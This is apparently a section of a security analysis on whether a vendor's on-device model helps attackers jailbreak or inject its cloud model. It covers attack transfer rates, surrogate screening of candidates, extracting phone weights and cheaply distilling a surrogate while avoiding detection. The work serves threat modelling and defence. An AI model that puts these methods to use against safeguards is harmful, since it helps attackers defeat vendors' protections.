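The results on gradients weaken one argument for the sibling's value, but an attacker could still use the sibling for a search that needs no gradients. The random search that matched GCG needed the model's probabilities for 250,000 candidates per request, which no attacker could realistically get from a cloud service, so it has to use a model on the attacker's own hardware. A sibling would do, but so would an open model from another developer. Nurlanov and colleagues prepared attacks on a group of such open models and succeeded on 51% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older cloud model, and 22% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

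### Published jailbreaks

A published jailbreak works less often once the vendor has trained against it. In the table above, the fixed text worked about a third of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, and never on GPT-5 Mini. Training Llama 3.3 to resist injections, which produced MetaSecAlign, cut the fixed text's success rate from 35% to 5%. The same training barely lowered the search's success rate, from 100% to 96%, but raised the median number of queries it needed from 14 to 37.

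Old jailbreak collections show the same decline. Lochab and colleagues list success rates for human-written jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests: 39% on Vicuna 7B, 0.8% on Llama 2 7B and 2.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same requests succeeded 33% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks made refusal more likely, plausibly because OpenAI had trained the model to recognize them. These models date from 2023, and developers have had longer to train newer ones against the same collections.

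Jailbreak techniques keep working longer than their exact wording does. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the successes of their search attack and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. An attacking model can reword a known idea until it works on the target. Published jailbreaks therefore still help an attacker who has no sibling model, but as starting points, and most of the effort goes into adapting them by querying the target.

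### One attack, with and without a surrogate

The most direct test is to run the same query attack twice, once with a surrogate and once without. Sitawarin and colleagues did this against Llama 2 7B, with 50 harmful requests and up to 25,000 queries for each. Without a surrogate, the attack tried random word changes, kept the best, and succeeded on 26% of requests. With Vicuna 7B as a surrogate, it succeeded on 48%. This version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so it shares an ancestor with the target, and the experiment comes close to testing a sibling.

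A gain of 22 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that a related model adds almost nothing. It is compatible with the finding that gradients matter little, because the surrogate was also used to filter candidates. At each step it screened 128 and passed on only the best 32, so the attacker didn't use queries on the rest. Someone with the target's weights can test candidates without limit and has less need of good suggestions, but an attacker who must use a query for every test benefits from discarding the bad ones first.

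Even so, the 22 points are the gain over having no surrogate, so they are not the added attack value. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't try an unrelated open model as the surrogate for Llama 2, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the common ancestor. Both versions of the attack also needed the target's probabilities. Paying to run the surrogate raised the estimated cost of a successful jailbreak from $0.60 to $1.54, so an attacker limited by money rather than queries would have gained less.

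### Harder targets and smaller budgets

The case that the sibling adds little is strongest where direct attacks nearly always succeed, but against some models they mostly fail. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' best query attack worked in under 5% of trials, and injections prepared with GCG on small open models worked in under 1%, so queries were still the better route. A high success rate on Vicuna or Qwen3-4B shows very little about models like GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet. Nearly all of Hagendorff and colleagues' conversational jailbreaks failed against Claude 4 Sonnet.

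Repeated attempts raise the success rate somewhat. Hofer and colleagues made four separate attempts to build each attack and tested every result six times. Their best method compromised GPT-5 at least once on 30% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also bring the success rate against GPT-5 Mini close to that of the weaker models. If so, attackers are limited by how many queries they can make, and a good surrogate reduces the number they need.

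*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related argument that existing query attacks spend many queries on changes that make no difference and are "impractical under tight query budgets". Stressing this problem helps the paper's case for its own attack, which is designed to use fewer queries. A better query attack would shrink the sibling's advantage, since the attacker could save the same queries without the sibling.

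The most a sibling could add depends on the attacker's query budget. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios within 800 queries, and half of those successes took more than 58. An attacker who lost the account after 58 queries would have succeeded in roughly 38% of scenarios. A sibling could therefore add at most 25 percentage points at 800 queries and about 62 at 58 queries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limits are zero at 800 queries and about 50 points at 13. The actual gain depends on how often attacks prepared on the sibling also work on the cloud model.

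## Whether attacks transfer better between language models of one lineage

Attacks prepared on one language model work more often on its close relatives than on other vendors' models. Two recent experiments, one on prompt injection and one on jailbreaks, found large gaps. It is hard to tell how much of each gap comes from lineage, because some models are easy to attack whatever surrogate the attacker used. Transfer also depends on how the models are related. A model and a lightly retrained copy share most of their weaknesses, while two sizes of one vendor's model may share almost none.

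### One source, seven targets

Hofer and colleagues used GCG to build prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, then sent them unchanged to seven other models. Each injection was the attacker's instruction in plain words, with 15 optimized tokens on either side that mostly read as gibberish. They built some injections for a single task and others, called universal, to work across many tasks.

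| Target | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Attacks succeeded on the larger Qwen models at between a third and three-quarters of their rate on the source model. The single-task injections worked equally well on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, even though Qwen3-235B has about seven times as many parameters.

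The researchers tested 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with the same four GCG runs and six trials of each result as in their other tests. They kept only combinations on which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, which is why that model's single-task rate is 61% here and only 23% in their main experiment. This selection is reasonable because an attacker would also discard strings that failed on the surrogate. But 20 combinations is a small sample, and the universal column depends on only four optimized strings. The differences among the Qwen targets could therefore be chance, although the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 is too wide for that.

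The gap could still be partly due to differences in the targets' own resistance to attack. GPT-5 resisted even most query attacks built against it directly, so strings from a 4-billion-parameter model were unlikely to do better. To isolate the effect of lineage, someone would have to attack Qwen3-32B with strings prepared on an unrelated small model, such as Gemma 3 4B, and compare the results. Hofer and colleagues used one source model for the transfer test and note that preparing strings on several models at once might raise the rates across vendors.

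Some of the success within the Qwen family may come from the attacker's plain instruction rather than from transfer of the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone worked in about 25% of tasks in a simulated Slack workspace and 20% of banking tasks, though almost never in the other two settings. If the larger Qwen models also follow plain injected instructions, the optimized tokens account for only part of the 22% to 36% success rates. The transfer comparison includes no test of the plain instruction alone on those models.

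Gemini 2.5 Flash is a partial exception to the pattern. Hofer and colleagues suggest that it may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do. It may also have been easier to inject. Nasr and colleagues used a fixed public text, without a surrogate, that sometimes worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but never on GPT-5 Mini.

Attacks written by people can also fail to transfer between vendors. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public competition in which 95 injections that had worked on a Qwen model worked on none of the closed models.

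### One target, six sources

A cleaner test of lineage holds the target fixed and changes the source. Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) did this for jailbreaks in *One Leak Away*. (This is not the Tan whose group ran GCG on models of three sizes.) They made five variants of the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Meta's open model, by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on a particular kind of example. They trained two variants on general instructions, two on programming exercises and one on school mathematics. The training was light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and took about 45 minutes on eight processors.

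They then prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on the parent model and on five others. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that worked on both the source model and the variant.

| Source of the jailbreaks | Alpaca (general) | Dolly (general) | CodeAlpaca (code) | CodeEvol (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (the parent) | 59 | 54 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
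| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The targets are the same in every row, so their own weakness can't explain why prompts made on the parent transferred so much better. The attack also worked on the unrelated source models, jailbreaking Llama 3 8B on 89% of requests, Gemma 7B on 95% and DeepSeek 7B on all of them, but the resulting prompts had no effect on the Llama 2 variants.

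The Llama 2 13B row is the most relevant to sibling models. Meta trained this model separately from Llama 2 7B, but on the same data and with similar safety training. Jailbreaks from the 13B model worked in 12 of 500 attempts, compared with 6 for Llama 3 8B and 4 for Qwen 7B. Sharing a developer, training data and a generation therefore raised the success rate by one or two percentage points at most.

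The search stopped as soon as a prompt worked on both the parent and the target variant, so these attacks relied on the target's answers and weren't pure transfer. In a later version of the paper, Tan and colleagues removed all access to the target, and the parent's jailbreaks still worked on 66% to 78% of requests. The attacker in that version first studies other fine-tuned variants of the same parent to learn which jailbreaks survive fine-tuning. Judging errors probably inflate all these rates somewhat, since two people who read 50 of the successes found 13 too vague to act on.

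The attack method affects transfer as much as the choice of surrogate does. Plain GCG, run on the parent, succeeded on average on 24% of requests to the Llama 2 variants and on 12% to 23% of requests to variants of three other models. Of the GCG prompts that worked on a parent, 38% to 70% also worked on its variants, so even 45 minutes of fine-tuning can stop half of the jailbreaks from working. The attack used for the table did better because it was designed to find prompts that would still work after fine-tuning. It also did better than GCG run on the variants' own weights, which succeeded on 47% of requests to the Llama 2 variants.

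When the researchers added safety training by mixing up to 2,000 examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 60% but stayed above 42%. Attacks also transferred between parent and variant in models from 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the researchers used a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen, which probably keeps a variant unusually close to its parent.

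### When an unrelated surrogate does as well

Llama 2 is unusually hard to jailbreak for a model of its age, so the near-zero rows in the table may understate how well attacks from unrelated surrogates transfer to other models. We can check this with the later version of Tan and colleagues' paper, which compares GCG run on the parent with GCG run on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together, for variants of other models. The figures are averages over five variants of each parent, using requests from HarmBench.

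| Parent of the variants attacked | GCG on the parent | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 3.0% | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% | 2.2% | 22.0 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 40.8% | 21.4% | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.6% | 1.2% | 10.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.0% | 10.8% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 16.2% | 10.8% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 25.2% | 23.6% | 1.6 |

The parent was the better surrogate every time, by 13 percentage points on average. For DeepSeek the advantage was trivial, and on a second set of requests the two outside models did slightly better than the parent, at 20.4% to 19.0%. An attacker targeting a DeepSeek variant would have gained nothing from knowing its parent, at least with this method. The comparison uses two outside models and only one parent, but an attacker could also use several outside models, since anyone can download open ones.

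Attacks again transferred poorly to Llama 2 13B, with a success rate of only 1.2% even though the pair of surrogates included the 7B model. Jailbreaks therefore rarely transferred between the two sizes of Llama 2 in either direction.

An attacker may not need a surrogate. Translating requests into another language worked on 24% of them against the Llama 2 13B variants, about twice the rate of GCG run on their parent. Tan and colleagues' own attack reached 70%, so the parent's weights still helped an attacker with a good method. For an attacker using plain GCG, the weights might have added very little to what translation could do.

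*AmpleGCG* (2024) reports a more striking case of a weak target, in which an unrelated model was more vulnerable than either model used to prepare the attack. GCG strings prepared on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together worked on 12% of requests to Llama 2, 58% to Vicuna and 67% to Mistral 7B, which comes from a different developer. Trying 158 candidate strings for each request, rather than one, raised the rates to 92% for Llama 2, 99% for Vicuna and 90% for Mistral. An attacker who can make that many attempts has less reason to look for a closely related surrogate.

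Some attacks developed on open models also work on unrelated commercial models. *SlotGCG* (2026), which chooses where in a request to insert the optimized tokens, prepared a set of tokens on 50 requests and applied it to 388 others. The paper reports that the tokens transferred effectively to several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nurlanov and colleagues' strings for Gemini 1.5 Pro are another example. These attacks mostly targeted older models and sought a harmful answer rather than an action by an agent, which may explain the apparent conflict with the rates below 2% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

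### Relatives that do not share weaknesses

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent. The clearest pattern was that models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimized on their own weights, while models trained only to imitate good answers were easy to jailbreak. This suggests that a vendor's choice of safety training can matter more than whether the attacker has a related model.

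The strongest evidence against transfer comes from models that accept both images and text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues used more than 40 open models to optimize images that would make such models answer harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were made for and almost never on others, even when the models shared a language model or an image-processing component. They transferred partially only between models that started from identical weights and were trained on slightly different data, or between two stages of one model's training. A vendor's on-device model would rarely be that close to its cloud model.

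Text attacks can also fail to transfer within a lineage, though image attacks may be a special case because an optimized picture can depend on very fine details of one network. Mitra (2026) found harmful transfer rates of only 1.4% to 7.9% between generations of Google's Gemma models. *AmpleGCG* reports poor transfer in both directions between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Early versions of Vicuna start from the first Llama and later ones from Llama 2, so it is unclear whether this pair has common weights. Hayase and colleagues' attacks never transferred between the two sizes of Vicuna.

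*ThinkTrap* (2025) found that shared fine-tuning data predicted transfer better than shared model family. Its attack ties up a service by making the model reason at great length, so the finding may not hold for jailbreaks. But it fits with *AmpleGCG*, which attributes the failed transfer between Llama 2 and Vicuna to their different training data. If this explanation is right, a vendor could train its phone and cloud models from separate starting weights and still give them common weaknesses by using the same safety examples for both.

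### Why related models fail on the same inputs

One explanation is that related models represent text internally in similar ways. A model's internal states are long lists of numbers, from which its later layers compute a reply. Fine-tuning usually changes these states only a little, so a string that puts the parent into an unusual state will put the variant into nearly the same one, with nearly the same effect on the reply. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) also link transfer to similar representations, and they increased transfer by distilling one model into another.

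Tan and colleagues tested whether a parent model's internal state predicts which jailbreaks will work on its variants. They ran GCG on each parent, recorded its internal state for every resulting prompt, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether the prompt would jailbreak a variant. The classifier was right 84% to 92% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 68% to 72% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. So the parent's internal state contains information about what will work on the variant. But only 88 of the 250 GCG prompts had jailbroken Llama 2 7B. Many of the prompts that failed on the variants had therefore never worked on the parent either, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognize which prompts work at all rather than which ones transfer.

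A more specific explanation is that models of one lineage may share the mechanism that makes them refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that in each, one pattern in the model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. Erasing the pattern made a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also showed, in one small Qwen model, that adversarial strings suppress this pattern. A fine-tuned variant probably inherits the pattern almost unchanged, so a string that suppresses it in the parent tends to suppress it in the variant.

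This explanation gives less reason to expect transfer from a small model to a large one. Models of different sizes usually have internal states of different lengths, so they can't literally share a direction. Each may have a pattern that serves the same function, but one meaningless string won't necessarily suppress both. That could be why so few jailbreaks transferred between the two sizes of Llama 2, although it doesn't explain the Qwen3 results.

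Shared training data is a third route for transfer. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and the examples never cover every case. If a vendor's collection contains few refusals in a rare language, every model trained on it may answer harmful requests in that language. Distillation can pass on the same gaps, along with any answers the large model should have refused to give. These gaps would help attacks written in ordinary language most. Other vendors' models may have the same gaps, since many developers train on the same public collections, and this may be one reason published jailbreaks often work on several companies' models.

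Differences in how models split text into tokens may also account for some of the drop between Qwen and the commercial models. The Qwen3 models all split text in the same way, but another vendor's model may cut a string of gibberish into different pieces, which could ruin an attack that depends on exact tokens. However, Llama 2 7B and 13B also split text identically, so sharing tokens is not enough on its own for attacks to transfer well.

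### What poor transfer between vendors implies

If attack strings prepared on a vendor's phone model rarely work on its cloud model, the phone model is of little use for transfer attacks. How much it adds also depends on how well strings prepared on other vendors' open models work on the cloud model. If those strings also fail, the attacker's baseline is lower, so the phone model can add more.

Suppose direct queries work against a well-defended cloud model on 5% of tasks, strings from open models on 1%, and strings from the cloud model's sibling on 25%, about the rate in the Qwen family. The sibling then adds between 19 and 25 percentage points, depending on how much the successes overlap. If strings from open models also work on 25% of tasks, the sibling could add anything from nothing to 25 points, and the gain will be close to zero if both sets of strings exploit the same weaknesses.

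The on-device sibling helps an attacker most when attacks transfer well within a lineage and poorly between vendors, as in Hofer and Tan's experiments. Anyone arguing that the sibling adds little needs evidence that attacks transfer well from unrelated models or poorly from the sibling. The failure of open surrogates against GPT-5 isn't enough, because it leaves the attacker with fewer alternatives to the sibling.

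The 25% in the example may be too high. The larger Qwen models are easier to inject than GPT-5, and training that makes a cloud model resist attack strings developed on other vendors' models could also make it resist strings developed on its own vendor's small model. Hofer and colleagues didn't test a small relative of GPT-5 as a source, so their results can't show whether one would have worked better than Qwen3-4B.

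Even if few attacks transfer, an attacker can still use a related surrogate to screen candidates before querying the cloud model, as Sitawarin and colleagues did. The surrogate only has to rank candidates better than chance, so one whose finished jailbreaks almost never work on the cloud model might still be good enough.

### Which pairs resemble a phone and a cloud model

The closest match to a vendor's on-device and cloud models is Qwen3-4B with the two larger Qwen models. A phone could run a model of about 4 billion parameters, and 235 billion is a plausible size for a cloud model. The models are also related in a realistic way, since Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) describes the smaller ones as distilled from the 32-billion and 235-billion ones. The main differences are that the targets are open models without a commercial service's safeguards, and that the attack was prompt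 injection. Strings from a related model might be less effective at getting a model to answer requests its developer had specifically trained it to refuse.

Llama 2 7B and 13B also come from one developer and one generation, and the attacks tested on them were jailbreaks. But the 13B model is less than twice the size of the 7B, and Meta trained both directly instead of distilling one from the other. That might explain why jailbreaks hardly transferred between them while injections transferred fairly well among the Qwen models. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the attack method, the goal and the age of the models, so the cause is uncertain.

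The models in each of Tan and colleagues' successful pairs are much more alike than a phone model and a cloud model normally would be. They have the same size and design, and one is a lightly retrained copy of the other. These pairs better represent the case where a company fine-tunes a public model for its service, and there the attacker can download that model and doesn't need a phone. Schaeffer and colleagues' near-identical models have the same limitation. If a vendor started its phone and cloud models from the same weights and then trained them separately for a long time, they would fall somewhere between these pairs and the two Llama 2 models.

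A vendor can replace its cloud model overnight, but a phone may keep an older model until its owner installs an update. The attacker may then have a model related to the previous cloud model, not the current one. The low transfer rates Mitra found between Gemma generations suggest that many attacks prepared on the phone's model would fail on the new cloud model.

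## How close real pairs are, and whether an attacker can get an equivalent

Vendors publish little about how their phone models relate to their cloud models. A phone model could be a compressed copy of the cloud model, a student distilled from it, or a separate model that shares some training data. A large cloud model won't fit on a phone even when compressed, so it is mainly unclear whether the phone model is a close student of the current cloud model or is less closely related to it.

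### What Google, Apple and Microsoft disclose

Google's newest phone model, Gemini Nano 4, has two versions. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the faster one derives from the open model Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable one from the larger Gemma 4 E4B. In the talk *Gemini Nano on Android* (AI Engineer, 2026), Florina Muntenescu of Google said that Nano has the same architecture as Gemma 4, with optimizations for Android devices. Keverenge's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported that in late August Google listed only seven phones that support the new model, all of them Pixel 11 models or Samsung foldables.

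Google says much less about how Nano 4 relates to the Gemini models in its data centers. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini family, Google said it had distilled the Nano models from larger Gemini models. Chou and Chang, who announced Gemma 4 as the basis for Nano 4, don't mention whether Google did so again. Google has described the Gemma line as based on Gemini research and technology, which could mean anything from shared software to full distillation. Android Developers' *Gemini Nano* explains how an app can use Nano on the phone and switch to Gemini Flash or Pro in the cloud when Nano is unavailable. Apps can therefore use the models as a pair, but Google could still have trained them separately.

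Nano 4 was probably distilled from some Gemini model, directly or through Gemma. But that Gemini model could be older than the current cloud model, and its answers could have made up a large or small part of Nano 4's training data.

Apple's phone and server models used to have clearly different designs. Apple (2025) described a phone model of about 3 billion parameters and a server model that is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each piece of text through only some of its subnetworks. The 2026 family also mixes designs. One of its phone models has 3 billion parameters. The other, Core Advanced, runs on Apple's most capable hardware and has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

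Apple says all five models in its 2026 family had a "common initial foundation", which could mean that they started from the same weights or that Apple used the same data and methods for each model's early training. The difference matters because, in Hong and colleagues' image experiments, a copy of the target remained a very good surrogate even after long further training. But Apple's models can't have kept identical weights, since they differ in size and design, and Apple then specialized and compressed each one.

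Apple also refined its models on Gemini's outputs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Apple has not disclosed which Gemini models it used or how much of the training data came from them. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* suggests that Core Advanced also learned from Gemini, but presents this as a guess. An iPhone's model may therefore be related to both Apple's and Google's cloud models.

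The closest known cloud relative of Phi Silica, the language model Microsoft supplies with Copilot+ laptops, was another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4. In December 2024, Microsoft described Phi Silica as a derivative of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that anyone can download. In its technical report on Phi-4 the same month, Microsoft said that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4's abilities. Those disclosures are two years old, and the relationship may have changed since.

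### Getting the weights off a device

Vendors protect some on-device models much better than others. One with very little protection was the classifier in Google's SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in pictures so that the Messages app can blur them. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found the classifier unencrypted among the service's files on a Pixel phone. They converted it into a form that lets them compute gradients, then altered pictures so that it misclassified them. Google had quantized the model, but the researchers recovered the weights closely enough that they saw no significant difference in its behavior.

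Guyomard and colleagues also explain why encryption is not enough to protect a model. A phone has to decrypt the model to run it, and someone with full control of the phone can copy it then. SafetyCore's classifier could be copied without this method.

Apple leaves many of its small models readable too. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's system software and devices and found readable parameters in 368 of them, about a third. The models they describe do narrow jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use. A stricter test of whether a file contains real weights cut the number of readable weight files from 281 to 238. They also found that Apple often ships the same file on several kinds of device, so one extraction can serve for many products.

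Apple's language model seems harder to reach. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the security company RSAC, reports that, as far as its researchers could determine, users and apps can't read the model's weights. They can only send it prompts through Apple's software, which the researchers believe also filters the inputs and outputs. The paper describes what ordinary users and apps can do, and someone who has broken the device's protections may be able to do more.

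The lack of a published extraction is only weak evidence that nobody has managed one. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied Core Advanced on a Mac by watching which files it read and how much memory and power it used. Simon didn't open the model files, because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. Criminals won't follow the license, and they have no reason to publish what they find. The design of Core Advanced may slow them down. The device keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts that a prompt needs, so a copy of the working memory at any one moment would contain only part of the model.

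A locked model still has some use as a surrogate. An attacker can send it prompts without a cloud account, discard those that fail, and try the rest on the cloud model. The attacker would see only text, without gradients or probabilities, and would have to get past the filters on the device. RSAC's researchers got past both the filters and the model's own training in 76% of 100 trials, although Apple has since strengthened its defenses. They attacked the on-device model, so their result doesn't show how many of the same prompts would work on Apple's servers.

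### Open models from the same vendor

The difficulty of extracting Nano 4, Google's newest phone model, hardly matters, because an attacker can download Gemma 4 for free. Google releases Gemma 4 under the open Apache license and invites developers to use it to prepare apps for Nano 4 (Android Developers Blog, 2026).

Nano 4 isn't identical to Gemma 4, because Google optimizes it for phone hardware and may have trained it further. For the previous Nano, *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) describes *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that improve the base model at one job, such as summarizing text. But faster processing and better summaries wouldn't bring a phone model much closer to cloud Gemini. Extracting Nano 4 should therefore add almost nothing for an attacker who already has Gemma 4, unless Google also gave Nano 4 extra training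 on Gemini's answers.

The phone may still give an attacker more than downloading Gemma 4 would, because AICore, the Android service that runs Nano, has its own safety filters. If these resemble the safeguard classifiers that Google runs in the cloud, an attacker could practice on them. Google's documentation doesn't describe how the two sets of filters are related.

It is also unclear how good a surrogate Gemma 4 is for cloud Gemini. Mitra found low transfer rates between Gemma generations, and if harmful prompts rarely carry over between Gemma models of similar size, they may not carry over well to a much larger Gemini model. In that case, neither Gemma 4 nor Nano 4 would help much with transfer attacks, though both might still help to screen candidates.

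Attackers can get models that may be related to OpenAI's cloud models, even though OpenAI has not put one on phones. In August 2025 the company released two open models, the smaller of which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that they were trained with techniques similar to those used for o3, then one of its cloud models. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training data, and it reports that the models' personality is similar to that of the models in ChatGPT. The tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o, so both split most text in the same way, which removes one obstacle to attacks that depend on exact strings.

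Similar methods and filters could give OpenAI's open and cloud models some of the same weaknesses, particularly if OpenAI used similar examples to teach both to refuse. Any resemblance would be strongest with the cloud models of 2025. These similarities don't show that the models share a lineage.

Given these open releases, extracting a phone model could help an attacker most when it is closely related to the cloud model and the vendor has published nothing similar. Apple's language models may meet both conditions, but they also appear to be the hardest to extract. An attacker who wants a model related to Apple's server models, or to any other closed model, might find it easier to make one than to extract one.

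### Making a relative from harmless questions

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, showed how an outsider might get an equivalent of the on-device model. They first tested whether models that process text similarly tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They then trained open models on a target's answers to harmless questions, and after this training, jailbreaks prepared on those models worked better on the target.

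They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and had every model answer each prompt ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's *strength* on that model. The jailbreak counts as a success if the highest score is at least 0.5.

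Taking ten answers matters because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. An attacker who sends each prompt only once would therefore succeed less often than these measurements suggest.

Because internal states differ in length between models of different sizes, Angell and colleagues compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal state after each one, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest internal states. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

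similarity = (links that appear in both models' lists) / (links that appear in at least one model's list)

Suppose two models share 59 of their 100 neighbors for every prompt. Together they have 141 different neighbors per prompt, so their similarity is 59/141, or about 0.42, on a scale where identical models score 1.

Using each of the 20 models as both source and target for every other gives 380 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The predictions were always good when the two models were highly similar. They were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so an attacker doesn't always need a similar model.

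The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group contains only six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. This is weak evidence that similarity matters more as models grow.

A surrogate can predict well even if few jailbreaks transfer. It might correctly rank 1,000 prompts from most to least promising when only five of them work on the target. An attacker needs only a good ranking to screen prompts, so the result is evidence that a similar model can guide a query attack.

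### What distillation changed

The researchers then made the models more similar to see whether transfer would improve. They trained a *student* model from one family to imitate a *teacher* from another. In an attack, the teacher would be the target. Qwen 2.5 7B imitated Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B imitated Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B.

Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions from a public collection, and the student trained on those answers in a single pass. The student also trained on 5,120 refusals it had generated itself, to preserve its ability to refuse. The researchers never sent a harmful request to any teacher during this process.

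Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which in the example above is like going from 44 shared neighbors per prompt to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are substantial, since few of the original pairs had a similarity above 0.5.

Transfer improved in all three pairs. Known jailbreaks that were strong on the student scored higher on the teacher after distillation than before, and so did new attack strings that the researchers optimized with GCG on the student's weights. The improvement appeared at every strength threshold they tried.

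Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text, and that a student model picks up this weakness even from harmless answers. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Transfer didn't rise in step with similarity during training, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. Extra training could also change which jailbreaks work on the student, regardless of which model wrote the answers. A comparison with students trained on an unrelated model's answers to the same questions would help separate these effects. The researchers also acknowledge testing only three pairs, one training setup and one kind of optimized attack.

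Distilling one model into another from the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, barely changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues expected this, because developers often distill their small models from larger ones or train both on the same data. They also suggest that a small model can imitate a larger one only up to a point. A vendor's phone model may therefore already be almost as similar to its cloud model as distillation could make it.

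An outsider's model starts further from the target and has more room to improve. The study doesn't compare the distilled students with siblings of the same targets, so it's unclear how close an outsider's model ends up to a true sibling. The sibling could still be much better, or the difference could be too small to matter to an attacker.

### What an equivalent costs

The method needs only query access to the target, which a cloud vendor sells to any customer through its API. An attacker could collect ordinary answers, train an open model on them, and prepare jailbreaks on that model in private. If this works well enough, securing the phone model won't stop attackers from getting a related model.

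Large-scale distillation is expensive for a company trying to reproduce a leading model's abilities, but an attacker needs only a useful surrogate. At 300 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 52,000 answers would cost about $160. All of Angell and colleagues' experiments took less than two weeks on one server with eight graphics processors, which would cost at most about $8,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. That includes generating roughly two million answers for their comparison of 20 models. Similarity also stopped rising well before the students had seen all the training data, so fewer answers might have been enough.

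Major vendors also forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train competing models. This gives an established company a strong reason not to distill without permission, because it could be sued or lose access. The ban does much less to deter someone who already plans to break the rules by jailbreaking the model.

Detection is a more serious obstacle. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, apparently so that someone could train another model on it. Google said its systems recognized the campaign as it happened. Angell and colleagues used about half as many questions, which is enough to attract attention if they come from one new account. But their questions were everyday instructions, which are harder to tell from normal use than repeated attempts to extract hidden reasoning.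 Google's report shows that a vendor can catch some distillation campaigns, but not how often it would catch a smaller one that used ordinary prompts.

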